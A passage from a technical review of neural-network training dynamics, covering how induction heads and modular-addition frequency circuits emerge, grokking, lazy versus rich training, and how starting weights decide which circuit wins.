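Hoogland and colleagues studied checkpoints in which previous-token heads appeared before induction heads. This seems to be the opposite order, but prefix-matching scores would show previous-token heads first even if the matching weights had begun to grow before them. The early growth of γ also supports the earlier objection to the random-token experiment, that an induction head might only copy at first.

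### How far the result carries over

Perpendicular vectors keep different items from interfering with each other, but they require at least 2N dimensions, and real word embeddings overlap. The proof of the timing also assumes that the question is always about the last pair. If it were about an earlier pair, every later position would contain some trace of the item, although the item's own label would contain the strongest. Training changes only α, β and γ, and it has no batch noise because it uses the average gradient over all possible inputs. Merging the query and key matrices removes another obstacle, because the attention score would otherwise depend on a product of two small quantities.

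The basic structure remains when some of these assumptions are relaxed. The researchers also trained a more conventional two-layer transformer from random weights, with separate query, key and value matrices, and its final weights showed the same pattern with some noise. Musat and colleagues extended the theory to a wider class of tasks. They proved that if training starts in their small set of directions, it stays there. Their evidence that training from random weights moves toward that set is only experimental. Their main proof also keeps the value matrices fixed. This is still common in such theory. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), for example, fixes the value and output matrices and trains only the attention scores.

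The N² law does not seem to hold for real text. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, doubling the sequence length reduces the number of steps before induction heads appear by about 35 percent. This is probably because a longer passage of real text contains more repetitions and more tokens to predict, while a longer context in the simplified task adds only distractions. Musat and colleagues proved that in long contexts the gradient for the induction circuit grows in proportion to how often the relevant pair occurs.

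The theory also predicts that supplying a finished output step saves little time when the context is long. Singh and colleagues found that supplying the copying part shortened the plateau considerably. However, their sequences had only two pairs, so N and N² were hardly different, and their model also had to learn its value matrices.

### An induction circuit in three gradient steps

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) froze some weights at random values. They generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's plays, except that within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character. That character varied from sequence to sequence, so to predict it a model has to look back at what followed the trigger earlier. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted these characters with more than 99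 percent accuracy after their first occurrence, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55 percent.

They then simplified the two-layer model by training only one attention matrix in each layer and the second head's output matrix. The embeddings, the value matrices and the first head's output matrix kept their random starting values. In a space with many dimensions, a random matrix turns each vector into a new one that is almost perpendicular to all the others, so almost any random matrix can give each piece of information its own direction. The first layer writes "the previous character was q" in one of these arbitrary directions, and the second layer learns to read it there.

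The first gradient step on the output matrix shows how training can find such associations. Suppose the model starts by treating every character as equally likely, and the possible answers are equally common. For each answer k, the step strengthens the connection from

(average input when the answer is k) − (average input overall)

to the output k. The input here is an evenly weighted average of the context. When the answer is k, the context must contain k, but the other characters are no more common than usual. The subtraction therefore leaves mostly k, and the model learns to copy k whenever it retrieves it.

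Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, three such steps are enough to build the circuit, first on the output matrix, then on the second layer's attention and then on the first layer's attention. This is the same order as in the model that starts from zero. Each step averages over unlimited data and assumes many dimensions, so three steps isn't a realistic training time.

Their experiments are consistent with this order. When they froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing useful during that time. When they froze the attention matrices instead, the output matrix learned the right associations from nearly even attention, although its predictions were still poor. Learning the second layer before the first was also easier than the reverse.

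They also calculated how much the random starting values of a trained matrix contribute to the associations it stores. In high dimensions this contribution is close to zero, so the associations come almost entirely from gradient descent. The finished circuit still uses random weights as wiring, much as the random transformers of Zhong and Andreas do.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains why an induction head can form late when the text also has simpler patterns. The target combines an induction task with a rule that copies the token from a fixed position. The model first learns part of the copying rule, then plateaus, after which the induction head emerges and both parts converge. The delay arises partly because the head's matching depends on products of small weights, which grow slowly at first. The mix of the two tasks also affects the delay.

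### How one gradient can reveal the relevant inputs

In an induction task, an untrained head already includes the answer in its average. A network gets no such help in the hidden-positions task of Barak and colleagues, where each of n inputs is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of the k inputs at hidden positions. Their comparisons between runs were evidence against the idea that training finds the solution by lucky search, and they also show mathematically what was growing during the plateau.

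They start with a single neuron that gives every input a weight of 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive. If training rewards agreement with the label y, the push on the weight of input i is

gᵢ = average of y · xᵢ · [1 if the sum of the inputs is positive, otherwise 0].

Because xᵢ² = 1, multiplying the label by a hidden input cancels that input and leaves a product of k − 1 values, while multiplying the label by any other input gives a product of k + 1 values. The size of gᵢ therefore depends on how well a majority vote correlates with the shorter or the longer product. When the products have an odd number of values, both correlations are small but not zero, and the shorter product's is larger. With 51 inputs and 4 hidden positions, the size of gᵢ is about 0.00115 for the hidden inputs and 0.00007 for the others. One exact gradient is enough to identify all four positions, even though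 the neuron has the same weight on every input and can't compute the label.

With a batch of 128 examples, the random error in gᵢ is more than 50 times as large as the signal. The two become equal in size only with a batch of several hundred thousand. Ordinary training can build up the signal over many steps, but this has little visible effect on the loss.

Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with random starting weights of 1 and −1 can learn the task this way, using batches of order n^k examples. They had no proof for normally distributed weights, but they measured gaps of similar size. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew during the plateau in a way that distinguished real training from training on noise.

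They worked out the full training curve for a simpler network that divides the inputs into k groups with one hidden input in each. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. All the weights start at 1, and if the training loss only rewards agreement with the label, the weight w on each hidden input follows

w′ = w^(k−1),

while the other weights have no gradient at all. With k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The other inputs in each group act as noise until w is large enough to outweigh them. With 100 inputs per group, this puts accuracy above 51 percent only after about two thirds of the time needed for a perfect solution. With 10,000 per group, it takes about 97 percent of the time.

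Nothing in these starting weights distinguished the hidden inputs from the rest. The distinction came from the labels, through the gradient.

### Does training stay in the tangent space?

All of this bears on Wentworth's proposal that the finished function lies in the parameter tangent space and that training stays there. Researchers call training *lazy* when the output remains nearly linear in the changes to the weights, and *rich* when the weights move far enough to change the features the network computes. The scale of the output can determine which occurs. For example, a network with one weight w and output c(w² − 1) might start at w = 1 and have to produce an output of 1. If c = 100, the weight only has to move to 1.005, and the linear approximation gives the same weight to three decimal places. If c = 0.1, the weight has to move to about 3.3, but the linear approximation gives 6.

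The induction model that starts from zero has to leave its tangent space. When all the weights are zero, only changes to the output matrix affect the output to first order, so the tangent space contains only fixed mixtures of the context. None of these mixtures can look up the label that followed a particular item. A network with random weights has a richer tangent space, but it can still be too small. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 hidden positions from 30 inputs. Barak and colleagues trained ten-neuron networks on this task, each with only about 320 weights. They proved that so few fixed features can't fit every set of positions unless the weights on the features are very large. Otherwise, training must change the features to learn every set.

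Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking can occur when a network starts lazy and later becomes rich. At first, gradient descent moves toward a function in the tangent space that fits the training examples. Many such functions may fit, and with squared error, gradient descent approaches the one that requires the smallest change in the weights. This function can be wrong on new examples if the network's starting features do not suit the task. Later, the weights leave the tangent space and reach a solution that generalizes.

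Their main example is a network that must learn y = ½(b · x)², where x is a list of D numbers and b is a fixed direction. At initialization, the network's tangent space favours linear functions over quadratic ones. A network restricted to this space needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn the target, while a network that can learn new features needs a number closer to D. For dataset sizes in between, the network first fits the data partly with a linear function, which raises its test error. Its neurons then align with b, and the test error falls.

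They also ran the test Kosoy had proposed, solving the linear problem directly and comparing the result with ordinary training. The network that learned features did better. This is evidence against Wentworth's claim for this task, though they chose the task because tangent-space methods handle it poorly.

A stronger test is to change only how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues did this by multiplying the network's output by a constant and adjusting the learning rate to match. Large constants lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and small ones removed it. The same adjustment worked for handwritten digits and for the one-layer transformer in which Nanda and colleagues had studied modular addition, where a constant of 0.15 almost eliminated grokking. In these networks, the delay evidently depends on how long training stays near the tangent space.

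The quality of the starting features also mattered. When the tangent space suited the task poorly, networks took longer to generalize but ended with a lower test error, because they had to learn better features. In another experiment, the researchers took labels from functions ranked by how easily the tangent space could express them. The network generalized at once with the easiest function, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized from the available data with the 100th. If the starting weights provide suitable features, training can use them, and the network generalizes without a long delay.

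On this account, weight decay may help a network leave the lazy regime, but it is not always necessary for grokking. Kumar and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on modular addition with p = 23 and no weight decay, and it grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes the two phases, a fast approach to the lazy solution and a slow move to the rich one. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor initialization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between the size of the weights and the delay as unclear.

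### How waves emerge from random features

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) follows the change from lazy to rich training neuron by neuron. The network has one hidden layer and learns in three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the training labels using the hidden layer's random features, which hardly change. In the second, the output weights pass information about the labels back to the hidden neurons, and each neuron begins to learn independently. In the third, the neurons affect each other.

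During the second stage, each neuron climbs toward a higher value of

E = ½ Σ_c [n_c(m_c − m)]².

Here n_c is the number of training examples with answer c, m_c is the neuron's average response to those examples, and m is its average response to all of them. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to examples with different answers. For modular addition with an odd p, Tian proved that every peak of E is a wave with a single frequency. The proof assumes that the neurons square their input and that the network trains on all the pairs. The peaks all have the same height, which fits the finding that different runs settle on different frequencies. A random sample on the order of p log p pairs is enough to preserve these peaks.

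The waves therefore come from the addition table. A neuron's random starting weights determine where it begins to climb, so they may influence which frequency it reaches. But they don't have to contain a recognizable wave. In the third stage, neurons with similar responses push each other apart, and the gradient shifts toward frequencies the network has not learned yet.

Weight decay in this model prevents the output layer from fitting the labels perfectly, which leaves the error that hidden neurons need to have a gradient. In Tian's experiments with p = 71 and 2,048 neurons, the network grokked with weight decay but not without it. Networks can also grok without weight decay if the hidden layer gets enough useful signal before the output layer has fit the data, for example because the initial learning rate is large. This would reconcile Tian's result with that of Kumar and colleagues.

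Tian argues that memorization has to come before feature learning. His equations suggest a weaker requirement, since the hidden neurons receive a useful signal almost immediately if the output weights start small. When he set the output weights to zero, features formed sooner for all three values of p he tested, and in deeper networks the speedup was sometimes tenfold. Removing the random output weights helped the circuit form because they had mostly been adding noise.

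Tian also calculated that as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, the signal that remains after the output layer has fit the data shrinks to zero, so the hidden neurons never learn their waves. In this limit, training stays in the tangent space, as Wentworth proposed, but the circuit for modular addition does not form. Very wide networks can still learn features if their weights and learning rates scale differently with width. Bietti and colleagues compare the updates in their model to one such scheme.

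## How starting weights decide which circuit wins

Networks that learn modular addition from different starting weights end up using different frequencies, although no frequency suits the task better than another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (Jianliang He and colleagues, 2026) explains how each neuron's starting weights determine its frequency, and what training still has to add before the network can do the task.

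### Competing frequencies in one neuron

The network has 512 hidden neurons and adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Given two numbers x and y, the neuron adds its input weights for x and y, passes on the sum if it is positive, and contributes to each answer in proportion to its output weight for that answer.

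Any list of 23 numbers equals a constant plus 11 waves of different frequencies, each with its own strength and phase. Every neuron therefore contains every frequency before training. After He and colleagues trained the network on all 529 pairs, each neuron's input and output lists were almost pure waves of the same frequency, and the output wave's phase ψ was twice the input wave's phase φ. This is the phase rule that Swaroop found, applied to a network that treats its two inputs alike.

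In an untrained neuron, the phases rarely fit this rule. For each frequency, let D = 2φ − ψ be the mismatch, and let α and β be the strengths of the input and output waves. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of all the others:

α′ = 2pαβ cos D

β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign before α²/β, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.) The first two equations resemble the two-number model because each strength helps the other grow. The cosine sets how fast they grow, and it is negative when the mismatch exceeds 90 degrees, so a wave with that large a mismatch shrinks at first. Under the third equation, the phases move toward agreement from any starting mismatch except exactly 180 degrees.

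Suppose a neuron contains two frequencies of equal strength, A with a mismatch of 30 degrees and B with a mismatch of 120 degrees. Solving the equations gives the following values of β, as multiples of the starting strength κ, with time in units of 1/(pκ).

| Time | Strength of A | Mismatch of A | Strength of B | Mismatch of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30° | 1 | 120° |
| 0.113 | 1.13 | 17° | 0.97 | 90° |
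| 0.226 | 1.36 | 8° | 1.00 | 60° |
| 0.585 | 10 | 0° | 1.7 | 6° |

B falls behind A while its phases turn. By the end of the table, B's phases fit almost as well as A's, but A is already six times as strong and growing much faster. When A's strength reaches 100, B's is only about 1.9.

A frequency that starts stronger can win despite a larger phase mismatch. If both of a frequency's waves start 50 percent stronger, everything in the equations happens 1.5 times as fast, and B would have beaten A with that advantage. He and colleagues saw both influences when they varied starting strength and mismatch in simulations. They also proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably wins.

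This has been called a lottery ticket mechanism, but favorable starting weights are common here. If a neuron's 11 mismatches are random, the smallest averages only 15 degrees, so nearly every neuron has a frequency that can grow almost immediately.

The equations assume that a neuron squares its input, but the neurons in the main experiments pass on positive sums unchanged. The substitution is reasonable for the finished network, which still answered every pair correctly when the researchers replaced its activation function with squaring. It works less well during training, where squaring made a few well-aligned neurons grow so much faster than the rest that training became unstable. With the usual activation, a neuron that started with a single frequency kept it, but weak waves also appeared at multiples of that frequency.

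### What training adds to the winning frequency

A frequency that wins inside one neuron is only an ingredient of the circuit. For a neuron with aligned phases and w = 2πk/p, the contribution to a possible answer j is proportional to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) · [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is highest at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and can easily outweigh it. These two terms cancel only when the network adds up many neurons of the same frequency whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

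When every frequency is represented equally, and apart from a common factor, the sum gives every answer −1, plus an additional p/2 for the right answer and p/4 for each of the answers 2x and 2y. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5. Twice the inputs, 18 and 10, score 4.75 each, and all the other answers score −1.

To test how much the balance matters, the researchers built networks of 128 neurons with perfect waves of fixed strength. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, but with only one frequency it averaged 1.64. When they kept all the frequencies but restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by treating all 23 answers as equally likely.

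Training has to align the phases, suppress ten of the 11 frequencies in each neuron, and bring the neurons to similar strengths. It doesn't have to spread the phases evenly, because the neurons develop independently at first and their random starting phases are already spread around the circle. He et al. proved that with infinitely many neurons this spread survives alignment. A network of 512 neurons has about 47 for each frequency, enough for most of the unwanted terms to cancel. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency wins in each neuron and also provide the spread of phases across neurons, which almost any large random draw would supply.

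### How weight decay removes the losers

In a separate run, He and colleagues used strong weight decay and trained on 75 percent of the pairs, and the network grokked. During memorization, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, though at different speeds. By step 2,200, one frequency was beginning to dominate in each neuron, but the others were still strong enough to help fit the training pairs in ways that did not generalize. Test accuracy was about 70 percent then only because the network treats x + y and y + x alike. It failed on pairs when neither order was in the training set.

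Until about step 10,000 the gradient kept the winning frequency growing while weight decay shrank the others, and the test loss fell sharply. After that the training loss was so small that weight decay dominated, slowly removing the remaining traces of other frequencies as test accuracy approached 100 percent. The starting weights had largely determined each neuron's frequency long before this, but the network could not generalize until weight decay had removed most of the other frequencies.

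### Predicting which frequencies survive

Frequencies can also compete across a whole network. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 in which all the neurons shared one embedding, 128 numbers wide. An untrained embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strengths, but only three to five survived training. In He and colleagues' network, all 11 frequencies survived somewhere, probably in part because each neuron had its own input weights and could settle on a different frequency.

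Ding and colleagues generated ten starting embeddings and trained each 50 times, with new random weights in the later layers and a new choice of training pairs each time. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived in a larger share of runs, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that initial strength matters, especially since changing the strength of one frequency by hand had the same effect. But the same embedding did not always lead to the same frequencies surviving, so the later layers or the training pairs must also have influenced the outcome. This may be because a frequency's growth, according to the equations for a single neuron, depends on how well its phases match in different layers, and the embedding contains only one side of that match.

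The researchers also measured how much each frequency changed during the first four training steps. A simple classifier using this measure and initial strength separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8 percent accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will die is right 83 to 90 percent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the two groups were balanced.

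Ding and colleagues, who include Michaud, also measured how closely the starting embedding resembled a perfect circle at each frequency, which bears on Michaud's picture of a circle in an untrained embedding. They found no clear evidence that a rounder circle improved a frequency's chances of winning, but the strength of its wave did matter.

The researchers then removed frequencies from the starting embedding. When they kept only the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network learned the task using just those two, sooner than usual. When they kept two random frequencies, the network had trouble learning the task and ended up with at least three. The good pair resembles a winning ticket's mask, because the researchers chose it after seeing a finished network. When they kept only the single strongest frequency, training brought back others that they had set to exactly zero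 in the embedding, and the network finished with four.

### Wide networks and lucky neurons

In modular addition almost every neuron starts with a usable frequency. Good starting points are much rarer in the hidden-positions task, where the label is the product of the inputs at k hidden positions out of n. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this task with a limited set of examples.

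In the main theorem, each hidden neuron starts with s of its n input weights, chosen at random, set to 1 and the rest set to 0. A neuron is lucky if its s inputs include all k hidden inputs, which happens with probability roughly (s/n)^k. A lucky neuron needs on the order of s^(k−1) examples to distinguish the hidden inputs from the others, whereas a neuron connected to all n inputs needs on the order of n^(k−1).

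For instance, with n = 50, k = 4 and s = 11, about one neuron in 700 is lucky. A network with 100 neurons probably has none, but one with 3,000 has at least one about 99 percent of the time. Up to constant factors, a lucky neuron needs about 1,300 examples instead of 125,000. Making neurons sparser reduces the number of examples a lucky one needs but makes lucky ones rarer, so the network has to be wider.

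Edelman and colleagues tested this trade-off in about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and fewer training steps. The same pattern appeared with ordinary random starting weights, although the proofs cover only sparse ones. Sparse starting weights helped further, and in smaller tests two nonzero weights per neuron worked best.

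This appears to conflict with Barak and colleagues' finding that extra width stops helping beyond a certain point. The results probably differ because of the data. They mostly gave their networks fresh examples at every step, so even an ordinary neuron could eventually accumulate enough signal. With a fixed and fairly small dataset, an ordinary neuron may never get a clear signal, and the network has to rely on neurons with lucky starting weights.

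Even a lucky neuron does not compute the answer before training. In the example, it narrows 50 inputs down to 11, and training still has to find the right four and combine several neurons into a working solution. This partial signal at initialization is rare, and it is useful only if it changes during training. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that a network restricted to fixed features, as in the parameter tangent space, needs on the order of n^k examples no matter how wide it is.

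### Three possible induction circuits

Musat and colleagues give the most detailed account of how starting weights affect the outcome for the induction circuit. In their two-layer transformer, the attention and output weights could in theory grow in 28 meaningful directions, but they grew appreciably in only four: the three that form the induction circuit and one that recalls memorized partners.

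The researchers checked these roles by deleting parts of the finished model. With only the three induction directions left, it still answered 75 percent of the questions that required looking back at the context, compared with 77 percent for the intact model. With any one of the three missing, it answered at most 5 percent.

Musat and colleagues call these directions a winning ticket because training confined to them went much as usual. The directions do not yet form a working circuit at the start. In a matrix of independent random weights, the component along any one direction is typically about as large as a single weight, which is enough for training to start from but far too small to perform a lookup.

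In a three-layer model, the circuit can form in three places, since any two layers can supply its two heads. Let b₁₂ be how strongly the attention of the head in layer 2 depends on the output of the head in layer 1, with b₁₃ and b₂₃ defined in the same way. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models, starting b₁₂ and b₂₃ each at a random value between 0 and 0.6 and every other component at zero. They confined training to the seven directions that make up the three circuits. After training, they identified the winning circuit by keeping only one circuit at a time and checking which gave the lowest loss.

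| Circuit | Its own matching strength at the start | When it tended to win |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | b₁₂, from 0 to 0.6 | when b₁₂ and b₂₃ were both large |
| Layers 1 and 3 | b₁₃, always 0 | when b₁₂ was larger |
| Layers 2 and 3 | b₂₃, from 0 to 0.6 | when b₂₃ was large |

Which circuit wins depends on more than the starting strength of its own parts. That strength predicts when the circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins, but the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seems to need a large b₂₃, which belongs to a rival. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 won in many runs even though all its parts started at exactly zero, and a larger b₁₂ helped it although b₁₂ is not one of its parts.

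This seems to happen because circuits share heads. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 1 and 3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1. A large b₁₂ strengthens the gradient that forms this head, which is probably how it can also help the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with the one in layers 1 and 2 because it needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the other needs layer 2 to do the matching. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large b₂₃ first encourages the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and can let the one in layers 1 and 2 win.

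The starting weights largely decided which circuit won in these models, but they did not contain a faint copy of it. For example, the starting weights held no trace of the circuit in layers 1 and 3, because a component of another circuit favoured it. The boundaries between some outcomes were also sharp, so a small change in one starting value could change which circuit won. These models are very simple and have fixed value matrices. In an ordinary transformer, many more components would start at nonzero values and affect each other.

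### Competition from memorized answers

An induction circuit also competes with memorization. A model that has learned that "York" usually follows "New" can often predict "York" without using any text before "New". In the two-layer model of Musat and colleagues, this memorization requires only one direction to grow, so it forms first. Once memorization produces the correct answer to a question, the loss on that question is close to zero, so the question no longer contributes to the gradient for the induction circuit.

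Let f_r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize. Let f_v be the share of questions about common tokens in which the usual partner is wrong and the right one appears in the context. Musat and colleagues proved that memorization multiplies the induction circuit's gradient by approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v.

If 10 percent of questions are about rare tokens and the usual partner is wrong for 20 percent of the others, the model can answer 72 percent of questions from memory. The induction circuit then grows at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 times its former speed, so its remaining growth takes about 3.6 times as long. The result assumes a large vocabulary, fully learned memories, and contexts in which the usual partner doesn't appear by accident.

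If their training texts differed in these shares, two models with identical starting weights could therefore form the circuit at very different times. Repetition in long contexts, by contrast, increases the gradient. A relevant pair that occurs three times triples it, which in this example would bring it back to 84 percent of its original size.

### Predicting induction heads in language models

No published study seems to have predicted, from the starting weights alone, which heads of a language model will become induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses the batch size and sequence length, not the starting weights, to predict when such heads appear.

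A model's design partly indicates where induction heads will form. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that they form in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of models with five or six layers that also contain ordinary neurons. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most of them form in the first half. The design therefore suggests which layers to search, but not which of the many heads in each layer will become induction heads.

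*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined previous-token attention in several Pythia models, each trained from different random seeds. This attention typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens, and the training step alone accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its strength. But the heads formed in quite different places, even among copies of the smallest model, which has 14 million weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared whole sets of heads and found that those in the middle layers differed most between runs. Weight decay made the heads considerably more alike, so the influence of the starting weights depends partly on how the model is trained.

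*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a three-step method for identifying circuits of attention heads in pretrained models. Success there would not show that anyone could identify the same heads before training. The test by Şahin and colleagues used later heads in their untrained state, but it relied on an early layer that had already trained alongside them.

A proper prediction would have to use the starting weights alone. For every pair of heads in different layers, a researcher could measure how strongly the untrained weights favour attention to the previous token in the first head and matching in the second. The researcher would record the pairs with the highest combined scores as the predicted circuits before training, then compare them with the heads that formed circuits, over many seeds. The three-layer experiment suggests that this ranking would often fail, because a pair's success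 can depend on the starting strengths of other pairs. A better predictor might simulate the early growth of all the pairs together, including those that share a head.
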